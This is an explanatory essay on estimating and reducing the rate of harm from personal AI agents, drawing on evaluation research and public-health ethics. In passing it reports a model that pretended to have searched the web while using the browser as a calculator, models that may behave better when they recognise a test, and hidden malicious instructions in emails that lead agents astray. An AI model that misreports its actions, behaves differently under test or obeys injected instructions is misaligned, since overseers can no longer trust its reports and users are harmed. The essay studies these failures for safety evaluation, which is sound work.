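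The study also measures consistency, which is more useful here than average success. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, Rabanser and colleagues score its consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². Two agents with the same 90% overall success rate can therefore score differently. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at a tenth scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every task scores 0.64. The first agent is easier to make safe, since the company can find the tenth task and block it.

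Overall reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, but the newest models broke fewer safety rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% might still have a good average.

### Average harm and the worst case

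A usage-weighted test includes each kind of task in proportion to how often real users assign it, so it estimates how much harm an agent will cause on average. In an adversarial test, testers look for the attacks or wordings most likely to make an agent fail. A new model can do better than its predecessor on one test and worse on the other.

In this invented example, users give an agent 10 million tasks, and 1,000 of those tasks involve an email or web page with a hidden malicious instruction.

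| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary tasks | 2 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Failure rate on attacked tasks | 10% | 1% |
| Harmful events in ordinary tasks | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful events in attacked tasks | 100 | 10 |
| Total harmful events | 300 | 410 |

The new model is ten times as good at resisting attacks, but it causes 37% more harm in total. If attacks were ten times as common, the old model would cause about 1,200 harmful events and the new one about 500. The new model is safer if attacks affect more than about 1 in 4,500 tasks, but the company can't tell from either failure rate whether attacks are that common.

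A company could detect the improvement against attacks with a few hundred runs of each model, but it would need more than two million runs of each to be reasonably sure that total harm had risen. This difference is a good reason to worry that companies will notice the improvement and miss the increase in harm.

OpenAI researchers have found that difficult prompts can be a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether several kinds of prohibited content would become more or less common in ChatGPT's answers with a new model. When the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, tests using prompts that had caused trouble before had predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Tests using a random sample of real conversations were right 92% of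 the time.

Adversarial tests are still necessary. Attackers look for an agent's weakest point and return to it, so last month's rate of attacks may be a poor predictor of next month's. A company also needs to find catastrophic failures before anyone exploits them, while their rate in ordinary use is zero.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *SCARCE*. They estimate how often a whole population of users would get a model to break its safety rules, given the proportion who are trying to. If nobody knows that proportion, the company can see how the estimate changes under different values, but the method cannot estimate the proportion itself.

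### Testing risky tasks more often

If failures are concentrated in a few kinds of task, a company can test those tasks more often than they occur in real use, then adjust the results for the difference. In the example above, it could run the old model on 1,000 attacked tasks and see about 100 failures, a rate of 10%. Since 1 in 10,000 real tasks is attacked, attacks would cause harm in 10% × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, of all tasks. A random sample of real tasks would need about 10 million runs to include 1,000 attacks.

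This method, called importance sampling when the corrections apply to individual samples, depends on knowing how common each kind of task is. If attacks were ten times as common as assumed, the estimate would be ten times too low. The method also doesn't make it easier to measure harm from ordinary tasks, which caused two-thirds of the old model's harm.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated the search for risky inputs. They gave three models maths problems made from templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of an OpenAI model's mistakes came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. They repeatedly shifted the sample towards inputs that had caused failures, and gave each failure a correspondingly lower weight. This method needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate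 the failure rate equally precisely. The reduction was much smaller where failures were less concentrated, under four times in one case.

The search has to start from some failures, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few. They measured error rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, at least 1,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million. A company could write templates for errands, varying the size of a payment or the number of recipients, but it would still have to think of the details that make an errand dangerous.

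Other researchers repeat the same request and look for rare answers, because a model may respond safely thousands of times before it does something harmful. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When they took only its most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

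To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original does counts as one-thousandth of an answer. They needed 10–20 times fewer samples than with ordinary testing, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

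*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events by retraining the altered model. The method was tested on events as rare as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, so an agent with an estimated risk of 1 in 10 million might really have a risk of about 1 in 600,000.

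These results come from small models and easily checked events, such as whether a particular token appeared in the output. The largest model Yang and colleagues tested had about 2.6 billion parameters. They also kept each prompt fixed, whereas a company would need to average over everything its users ask for. The altered model may also find one way to fail and keep repeating it. If the original model has other ways to fail that the altered one almost never produces, the estimate can be far too low without any sign that it is wrong.

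### Extrapolating from the worst requests

A company can also use the most failure-prone requests in a small test to predict how bad the worst request will be among many more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed this method at Anthropic. (They are not the team behind AutoElicit.)

Testers can first measure each request's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even for requests that have not yet produced it. In a test of 1,000 requests, suppose the tenth-riskiest request (the top 1% mark) has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing harm, and the riskiest (the top 0.1% mark) has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have about a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, and the riskiest of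 100,000 about a 1 in 10 chance.

The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high, and extends the line to make the forecast.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time for dangerous chemical and biological information, and 72% of the time across all tests of this kind. They also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the requests, which could be high even when no single request was very likely to cause one.

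The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the line stays straight. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain how the forecast can fail even when the first assumption holds. Suppose one request in 100 million is likely to make a model misbehave. A test with a million requests will probably contain none of these, but ten billion real requests will contain about 100. A line fitted to the other requests cannot predict how the model will respond to them.

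Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts that the dataset marked as toxic, forecasting how likely the worst prompt was to make a model begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. The approach seems promising, but those experiments used a password game and a simulated grid with traps, neither of which resembles a mailbox.

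Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the original test, but personal agents would require forecasts for much larger ones. Going from 1,000 test tasks to 10 billion real ones is a 10-million-fold increase. Measuring the probabilities would also be harder. Jones and colleagues could often read the probability of a specified answer directly from the model, but an agent may empty an account through a huge number of different action sequences. A company would therefore usually have to run each task many times.

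### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues randomly sampled conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then checked the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations so the researchers could check their predictions.

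The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and that the replay works like the real product. Williams and colleagues compared predictions with real rates for three models, and the two typically differed by a factor of 1.75. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was about "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how the tools worked.

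For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay did better than that assumption where rates changed substantially, which is when a company most needs a warning.

Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model will recognize a test and behave better than usual. An AI detector flagged at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

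Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on the state of a mailbox, a shop or a bank account. The company cannot let an unreleased model act on the real accounts, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. An AI judge could not reliably tell the imitation from the real thing when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses. Coding sessions are a favourable case, however, because the company can restore an old copy of the code but not the stock and prices of every shop a user's agent visited.

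Replay also has the same sample size problem as any other test. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, which would add the assumptions of importance sampling.

Outside researchers usually cannot do any of this with recent data because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private and companies usually cannot share them. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful for chatbots. There seems to be no comparable public collection of tasks that people have given to personal agents.

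### Monitoring after release

Ten million people who each give an agent 1,000 tasks a year produce about 27 million tasks a day. A single day of real use therefore includes almost as many tasks as the rule of three requires for the test. Those tasks are representative by definition, but any harm they cause happens to real people.

A gradual release would limit the damage. If a company gave a new version to 1% of these users, they would complete 30 million tasks in about three and a half months. An agent at the limit would cause about three serious events in that time, compared with about 300 if everyone had received it at once. The early users would have to be a random sample, unlike the Pro subscribers who received Dots first. A gradual release would miss harms that appear only when most people have the agent, such as an overloaded refund office.

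Finding three events among 30 million tasks is difficult. If an automatic checker wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless tasks, people would have to examine 3,000 false alarms. Some records may also be unavailable for review. Williams and colleagues' data left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, which may contain some of the most sensitive information.

Medicine offers a good model for separating the harm a product causes from harm that would have happened anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller after its approval. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, so if none had liver problems, they could conclude that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 of those patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they also recruited a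 similar group who did not receive it. A company that counts missed payments among its agent's users would need a comparison group too, because some of those users would have missed payments without the agent.

Monitoring can give earlier warnings if it includes near misses. A company could count how often its safeguards stopped an agent from making a large unauthorized payment, since blocked attempts should be far more common than payments that got through. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest tracking the most failure-prone requests after release to forecast how long a model can stay in use at low risk. Either approach could mislead if the failures that get past safeguards differ from those the safeguards catch.

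### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Databases of AI incidents are not enough to estimate how often agents cause harm, because they don't record how many tasks or users were at risk and they include only some of the harmful events.

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that entries in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers build from news coverage, grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, said that part of the increase is due to greater media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and not all of their stories reach the database.

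Suppose the number of reported incidents rises from 100 to 150 while people give agents three times as many tasks. If reporters covered 1% of incidents at first and still do, the risk per task has halved. If their coverage has doubled to 2%, the risk has fallen by 75%, and if it has dropped to 0.5%, the risk has not changed. Reports can therefore increase even as agents become safer, and they may decrease only because journalists have lost interest.

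The totals also depend on how each database collects its cases. According to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's collection has more than 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database has more than 1,600. The OECD uses AI models to search international news, while the AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took a surge in incidents as a sign that current efforts to prevent harm may be falling short, but it also notes that people were using AI more, which makes the surge weak evidence. CSET's main purpose was to work out how AI causes harm, and it identified six mechanisms. Incident reports are better suited to this because even one well-documented case can reveal a mechanism.

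Social media has many more complaints, but they have the same problem. Rowe and colleagues used an AI model to find 575,000 posts about AI harms among 5.7 million Reddit posts. That 10% share doesn't measure how many people AI harms, because they chose the forums where such posts were most common, counted some fears as well as actual events, and found that about 30% of the posts they checked in the "harm" group did not belong there. They suggest that such posts could give early warning of new harms, and they found growing concern about agents' effects on privacy and security.

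Drug regulators have dealt with voluntary reports for much longer. In their guidance, they advise companies not to use such reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents would help, but Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious ones.

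### What developers would need to publish

Outsiders could calculate a rate and see who bears the risk only if a developer published at least four things for each version of its agent.

- **Tasks.** The number of tasks in the period, with a definition of a task, divided into broad types such as email, purchases and file changes. A total for all tasks could hide a dangerous type that few people use.
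- **Users.** The number of people who gave the agent a task, and the number whose agents still had access to an account or device.
- **Events by severity.** The number of harmful events at each level of severity, including harm to people who do not use the agent. The developer should explain how it looked for them and estimate how many it missed.
- **Distribution across users.** The number of users with no events, one event, two events and so on, with separate figures for groups such as heavy users and people who have switched off approval requests.

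The first three let anyone calculate the risk per task and per user. The fourth lets them count repeat events, which, as in the earlier example, can show whether some users are at much higher risk than others.

Separate figures for each group would also let outsiders check whether an agent met that group's limit. By the rule of three, if 3,000 users with failing memories went a year without a serious event, their average yearly risk would probably be below 1 in 1,000, the group limit suggested earlier.

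Companies could do all this without publishing anyone's messages or purchases, although they might have to combine very small groups to protect people's privacy. A more serious problem is that the companies that look hardest for harm will find the most and may appear the least safe. An independent auditor could reduce this problem by adding a known number of simulated harmful events to each company's records and publishing the share that its checks caught. If one company caught 80% of them and another caught 20%, readers could see that the second company might be reporting less harm because it missed more, not because its agent was safer.

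## Changing the product for everyone or targeting high-risk users

Suppose the company in the earlier example can afford one new safeguard. Its 10 million users have 1,380 harmful events a year, 380 of them due to the extra risk from the 2% of users who are reckless. The company could change the product for every user (a population-wide measure) or only for users or uses it has identified as high-risk (a targeted measure).

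### How many events each measure prevents

A safer default setting that cut everyone's risk by 20% would prevent 276 events a year. A targeted measure that found half of the reckless users and removed 80% of their excess risk would prevent 152. If reckless users had 100 times the ordinary risk instead of 20 times, the targeted measure would prevent more events than the default setting.

| | Risk ratio 20 | Risk ratio 100 |
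|---|---|---|
| Events per year without a new safeguard | 1,380 | 2,980 |
| Excess events among reckless users | 380 | 1,980 |
| Events prevented by the safer default | 276 | 596 |
| Events prevented by the targeted measure | 152 | 792 |

Each measure would prevent 400 events at a risk ratio of 51. At a ratio of 20, the targeted measure could match the default only if the company found about 91% of the reckless users, which would be hard to do without also flagging many other people.

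### Screening errors

If the company's screening finds half of the reckless users and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users, it will flag 100,000 reckless users and 98,000 ordinary ones. Almost half of the flagged users will be ordinary because ordinary users outnumber reckless ones 49 to 1.

A lower threshold would find more reckless users but also raise more false alarms. If it found 80% of reckless users and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary users, the company would flag 160,000 reckless users and 490,000 ordinary ones. This would prevent 243 events, still fewer than the default would.

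Screening users by their settings involves less guesswork, because the company knows exactly who has turned off approval requests. But if users turn them off as often as they do in Claude Code, screening on that setting alone would flag far too many people.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. Requiring an extra confirmation before large payments would slightly delay the 98,000 ordinary users flagged by mistake. Closing their accounts would prevent only about ten events a year among them, and would take away a product that nearly all of them were using safely.

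Even with these errors, the targeted measure affects only 198,000 users and prevents 152 events, or one for every 1,300 users affected. The default affects all 10 million users and prevents one event for every 36,000. The default therefore prevents more events for the same total inconvenience only if it inconveniences each user less than about a twenty-eighth as much as the targeted measure does.

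### Defaults, undo and spending caps

Some population-wide measures can meet that test because they require almost no effort. *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable and Effective Than Others?* compares two ways of giving women more folic acid before pregnancy. A leaflet works only if a woman sees it, reads it, understands it, buys the supplements and takes them. If 80% of the women who reached each step completed it, only about a third would take the supplements. If millers add folic acid to all commercial flour, women only have to keep eating products made with flour.

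A safe default protects even people who would never read a page of security advice. An agent that by default can read email but not send it is safer for everyone who only wants summaries, including people who never open the settings. A default fails when it blocks something most people want. OpenClaw users who find all the tools switched off will switch some back on, possibly more than they need.

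An undo function burdens users even less, since only those who have had a mishap use it. If an agent moved files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately, most users would never notice. Someone whose folder was wrongly deleted could get it back if they noticed within that time. Undo can't reverse the leak of a bank statement, but if the agent waited briefly before sending each email, the user would have a chance to stop it.

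Spending caps mainly reduce the severity of mishaps. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistaken purchases, of which 990 cost $40 and ten cost $5,000. The total loss is $89,600. If purchases over $200 need approval and users reject all ten large mistakes, the number of mistaken purchases falls by only 1%, but the loss falls by 56%.

The cap would interrupt many correct purchases too, since many people who shop through Muse spend more than $200 at a time. A company could let users choose their own cap, but the default should probably be low, because many people will never change it.

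### Approval requests and warnings

Approval requests are much more demanding, and they become less effective as people get used to them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen many requests were less likely to refuse a dangerous command. If repetition caused that drop, adding dozens of requests about harmless actions would lead users to approve 95 of every 100 dangerous commands instead of 83. Requests that each seem sensible could therefore do more harm than good overall.

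Supervision also often frustrates users. Ma and colleagues sorted the concerns in OpenClaw users' Reddit posts into six groups, such as dependability and affordability. In all six, users who described supervising the agent mostly did not get what they cared about. People post more when they are annoyed, so the posts may overstate the frustration, but users may still have little patience for more requests.

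Users can ignore a warning, so it burdens them less than an approval request but may also achieve less. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *Safety Nudges* with a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each answer from ChatGPT or Claude. If the model finds a problem, such as flattery or a possibly invented fact, the extension puts a coloured label under the answer without blocking it. The user can click the label for an explanation.

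Forty-five people in the US, who all said they used chatbots for at least an hour a day on average, tried the extension for two weeks. In the first week it recorded problems without showing them, and in the second week it showed the labels. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that the extension had made them more aware of potential harms.

Their behaviour changed much less. Elangovan and colleagues counted how often a person's first message after a flagged answer asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot. People did this after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

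The labels may have made some people less careful. Participants reported slightly less checking in the second week on five measures, such as how often they looked at cited sources, although only one of the declines was statistically significant. One participant felt more comfortable trusting answers that the extension had not flagged. That trust could be misplaced, because the checking model's judgement of whether a conversation contained a problem matched the researchers' in only 75% of test cases. A second person agreed with the researchers in 71%, so the judgements were hard for people too.

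The study had no control group. Participants also earned a bonus for rating the warnings, so they probably paid more attention than most users would. The extension flagged about 44% of answers, and few people would keep reading warnings at that rate for a year. With agents, a warning can also come too late, such as after the agent has sent an email.

### Limits for particular users and tasks

Some limits apply to everyone but affect few people other than those they are meant to stop. For example, a company could let each agent write to at most 20 people a day whom its user has never contacted. Most users would never reach the limit, but a fraudster would need 50 days to write to 1,000 strangers, which gives the company more time to notice. The fraudster could open more accounts, so the limit would work only if new accounts were hard to get.

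A company can also target risky tasks instead of risky people. Suppose 2% of tasks involve a large payment, a mass deletion or a new permission to send messages, and these tasks produce 30% of the 1,380 events. An extra check that stopped half of those events would prevent 207 a year, more than the targeted measure in the first example. An ordinary user with 500 tasks a year would see the check about ten times. The company would not need to identify reckless users, but it would have to stop people from switching the check off.

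Vulnerable users are harder to protect in this way because the danger may lie in an ordinary task, such as an order they have forgotten placing. A company could offer lower spending limits, a daily list of purchases, or an option for a relative to approve payments. If people choose these protections themselves, the company raises no false alarms and does not have to search their messages for signs of dementia or debt. However, some of the people who need the protections most will not realize it. A relative could set them up, but some relatives steal, so the user should be able to see and reverse the arrangement.

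Most companies would do best to combine both kinds of measure. In the original example, the 20% default and the targeted measure would together prevent 398 events, slightly fewer than the sum of 276 and 152, because the default already removes a fifth of the reckless users' excess risk. *A policy assessment tool to identify causes of inequities that influence obesity prevalence* describes a similar approach from a World Health Organization commission, which favoured measures that cover everyone but do more for people with greater need. For agents, this could mean a spending cap for every user and a lower one for people who have asked for help with money.

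### How a measure for everyone can widen inequality

A safeguard can make everyone safer but help the people at greatest risk the least. Frohlich and Potvin (2008) made this argument in *Transcending the Known in Public Health Practice* against relying only on Rose's population-wide approach. They thought population-wide measures could fail when health officials' social and cultural assumptions differed from those of the people they were trying to help.

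*A conceptual framework for selecting appropriate populations for public health interventions* summarizes the rest of Frohlich and Potvin's case, which is that population-wide measures leave causes such as poverty in place and that people differ in how well they can use what a measure offers. Frohlich and Potvin therefore wanted to keep measures for everyone and add others for "vulnerable populations", meaning groups whose shared social circumstances expose them to many risks at once.

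The table applies the argument to two hypothetical safeguards. Confident users start with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and users with failing memories start with a risk of 5 in 10,000. A warning halves the risk for confident users, who understand and act on it, but cuts the risk for users with failing memories by only 10%. A safer default cuts everyone's risk by 20%.

| | Confident users (events per 10,000 a year) | Users with failing memories (events per 10,000 a year) | Risk ratio | Difference |
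|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| With the warning | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4 |
| With the safer default | 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 3.2 |

The warning widens inequality as measured by the risk ratio, which rises from five to nine, but not as measured by the difference in risk, which stays the same. The default does more for users with failing memories by either measure.

However, the warning would prevent more harm in total. If 1% of 10 million users had failing memories, the warning would prevent 500 events and the default would prevent 208. A company that looked only at the total would choose the warning and leave its most vulnerable users almost as exposed as before.

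This choice may seldom arise with real warnings, because few of them halve anyone's risk. In public health, measures that require more effort from the people they are meant to help seem to be less effective and to spread their benefits less equally. According to *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable and Effective Than Others?*, information campaigns about folic acid widened the gap between richer and poorer women more than adding folic acid to food did.

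A default can still affect users unequally. For example, an approval screen with small print or a ten-second time limit would work badly for people with poor eyesight or slow reactions. A company should measure a new default's effect on these users separately before relying on the average effect.

### Restrictions for a gain that people hardly notice

For an ordinary user in the main example, the 20% default lowers the yearly risk of a harmful event by 1 in 50,000, which is worth 20 cents if an event costs $10,000. Most people would give up 20 cents to avoid an annoying screen, so it is fair to ask what entitles a company or regulator to impose one.

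According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose himself called the balance of benefit and risk in population-wide measures "worrisome". Targeting also has more popular appeal. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" in prevention, which draws money and political attention towards the people who seem most likely to benefit.

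The philosopher Stephen John, of the University of Cambridge, addressed the problem in a 2011 paper, *Why the Prevention Paradox is a Paradox, and Why We Should Solve It*. In a later essay, *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, he recalls a prominent epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's ideas. After the talk, the epidemiologist complained that the police had fined a friend for driving "just over 80" on the motorway, and asked why the police bothered with people like that instead of boy racers.

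One explanation is that people are bad at the arithmetic. John prefers the explanation that there are good moral reasons both to help the people at greatest risk and to do the most good overall, and that these reasons can conflict. He compares this to a doctor weighing a patient's welfare against the patient's wishes. On this view, someone could accept every number in the example and still reasonably object to the default.

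#### Adding up small benefits

The case for a population-wide measure is that small benefits to many people can add up to a large one. *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) gives an example in which 300 million people each have a 2 in 10 million chance of dying from a disease. Halving that chance would prevent 30 deaths, although each person's risk would fall by only 1 in 10 million, about the risk of an average car trip.

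The philosopher Tony Hope used the example of a trapped miner to show what can go wrong if people consider only their own risk. Each rescuer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a party of 100, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance in a party of 100,000. Every rescuer would therefore prefer the larger party, even though about ten of its members would die to save one miner.

Kelleher thinks the analogy is incomplete. The rescuers take on a new risk, whereas a government that declines to fund prevention leaves people with a risk they already had. Many people could also reduce a small risk themselves, for example by exercising. He still reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument.

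He still has to answer the view that help should go to whoever has the strongest individual claim to it. The philosopher Norman Daniels imagines having only five tablets to give out. Alice will die without all five, and five other people each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying unless they get one. Either choice saves one life on average, but Daniels would give the tablets to Alice.

Kelleher agrees that Alice has a stronger claim than any one of the other five, but he does not think that comparing claims one by one should decide the matter. He imagines two automated firing squads, one that will shoot a particular prisoner and another that will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. If there is time to stop only one, he sees no reason to prefer the first, even though its prisoner is in far greater danger than any one of the 1,000. If he is right, preventing several deaths among people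 at low risk should take priority over preventing one certain death. He admits that this depends heavily on an intuition about an odd case, and others could easily not share it.

These examples are about whom to help with limited resources, and nobody in them has to give anything up for a tiny benefit. With agents, the small burdens on users have to be added up along with the small benefits. At $10,000 per event, preventing 276 events saves $2.76 million, or about 28 cents per user. If people value their time at $15 an hour, a default that takes each user more than about 66 seconds a year costs more than it saves. This calculation supports a holding folder for deleted files much more clearly than it supports a weekly approval request.

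#### Judging by each person's own prospects

In most prevention, the same person bears the burden and receives the benefit. Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, argues that this is the morally important feature of the paradox and that it can justify not introducing a preventive measure. If users knew about the 1 in 50,000 reduction and would still rather have the time, it would be hard to defend forcing the default on them for their own good. Without the default, the 276 events would still happen, but they would result from a risk that each person had thought worth taking.

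This argument is strongest when people understand the risk, but most users do not know how often their agent makes mistakes. The company is much better placed to know. It could start everyone on the safer setting and let informed users change it. That respects people's choices but gives up some of the benefit, because many of the reckless users may change the setting.

Users also differ in what they have to gain. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) considers ex-ante contractualism, which judges a policy by whether each person could accept it given their own prospects beforehand. John concludes that the theory matches people's intuitions in many of Rose's cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

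Under a theory of this kind, a default can be the right choice even when its total cost exceeds its total savings. Suppose the default takes 30 cents' worth of each user's time. The total cost is $3 million, more than the $2.76 million saved. Ordinary users each lose 10 cents on balance. Users with 20 times the ordinary risk each gain $3.70, because the default saves them $4 in expected losses. When people are compared one by one, the default is favored because each high-risk user would lose much more without it than each ordinary user would lose with it.

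How strong a claim high-risk users have on everyone else's time depends on why they are at high risk. Reckless users have a weak claim because they could get most of the protection by switching their safeguards back on. People with failing memories have no similar way to protect themselves, so their claim is stronger. Kelleher warns against relying too much on this distinction, because officials may be quick to blame people for things they could not easily control.

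It can also be unclear who is worst off. Żuradzki (2026), in *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, examines the idea that raising someone's chance of survival matters more the lower it is to begin with. In his example, people aged 55–64 are more likely to catch a virus, while people aged 65–74 are more likely to die if infected. The younger group as a whole has a very slightly higher risk of death, but among infected people, the older group's risk is more than three times as high. Who has the strongest claim to a vaccine therefore depends on which groups an official compares.

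With agents, the users at greatest risk per task can also differ from those at greatest risk per year. A person with a failing memory who gives an agent 50 tasks a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, averages 0.005 harmful events a year. A heavy user with 5,000 tasks, each at a tenth of that risk, averages 0.05, which is ten times as many. A company that gives priority to "the users at greatest risk" has to say whether it means risk per task or per year, and Żuradzki offers no general rule for choosing.

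### When other people bear the harm

Thompson's argument does not apply when an agent sends a friend's medical news to the wrong person. The user saves time by skipping approval, but the friend, who never agreed to the risk, loses their privacy. This gives a company a much better reason to make approval compulsory, even if the user gains very little from it. The company could let people switch off approval for deleting their own files but require it for messages that contain somebody else's private information.

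A user might object that one unchecked agent adds almost nothing to anyone's risk. *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* notes that people who refuse vaccines can make the same argument. But contractualists ask which general rules everyone could reasonably accept. A rule that lets all 200 of a friend's contacts run agents without checks may put that friend in more than negligible danger, even if one such agent would not.

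The harm also depends on who suffers it. *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* makes this point about infection, which is much more dangerous for some people than for others. A leaked home address is a nuisance for most people but could be deadly for someone hiding from a violent former partner. The agent cannot reliably tell who is at risk, which is a reason to check every message that gives out an address.

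The share of harm that falls on people other than the user therefore matters. The most detailed evidence comes from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). They collected 499 publicly reported incidents in which generative AI was at fault from two databases, and classified each by hand according to who was harmed, the kind of harm, and what had gone wrong.

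Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the system. The most common cause was malicious use (198 incidents, about 40%). Many of these involved deepfakes, such as a fake video of an executive used to defraud a company. When users were harmed, the most common cause was an AI system presenting false information as fact.

If harm from personal agents followed the same pattern, targeting malicious users would be more valuable than the main example suggests. It may not, because making deepfakes is quite unlike handling someone's email. Ordinary users can also harm outsiders without malice. For example, Li and colleagues mention several magazines that closed their online submission forms after receiving too many poor AI-generated stories.

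An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, by Velázquez and colleagues, found the opposite. The vast majority harmed the person using the system, and most involved no malice. The analysis covered all kinds of AI, and Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. Differences in method may also have contributed. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents. When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, Li and colleagues kept the two most severe. They judged severity partly by how large a group each harm affected, which would favour harm to the public over harm to one user.

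Neither collection is a representative sample of all harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sensational events such as deepfakes may be overrepresented, and that slowly accumulating harm is unlikely to appear at all. Journalists will rarely report that an agent deleted someone's holiday photos. Suppose a database contains 300 incidents that harmed outsiders and 100 that harmed users. If journalists reported 1 in 100 of the first kind and 1 in 10,000 of the second, the actual totals would be 30,000 and 1 million.
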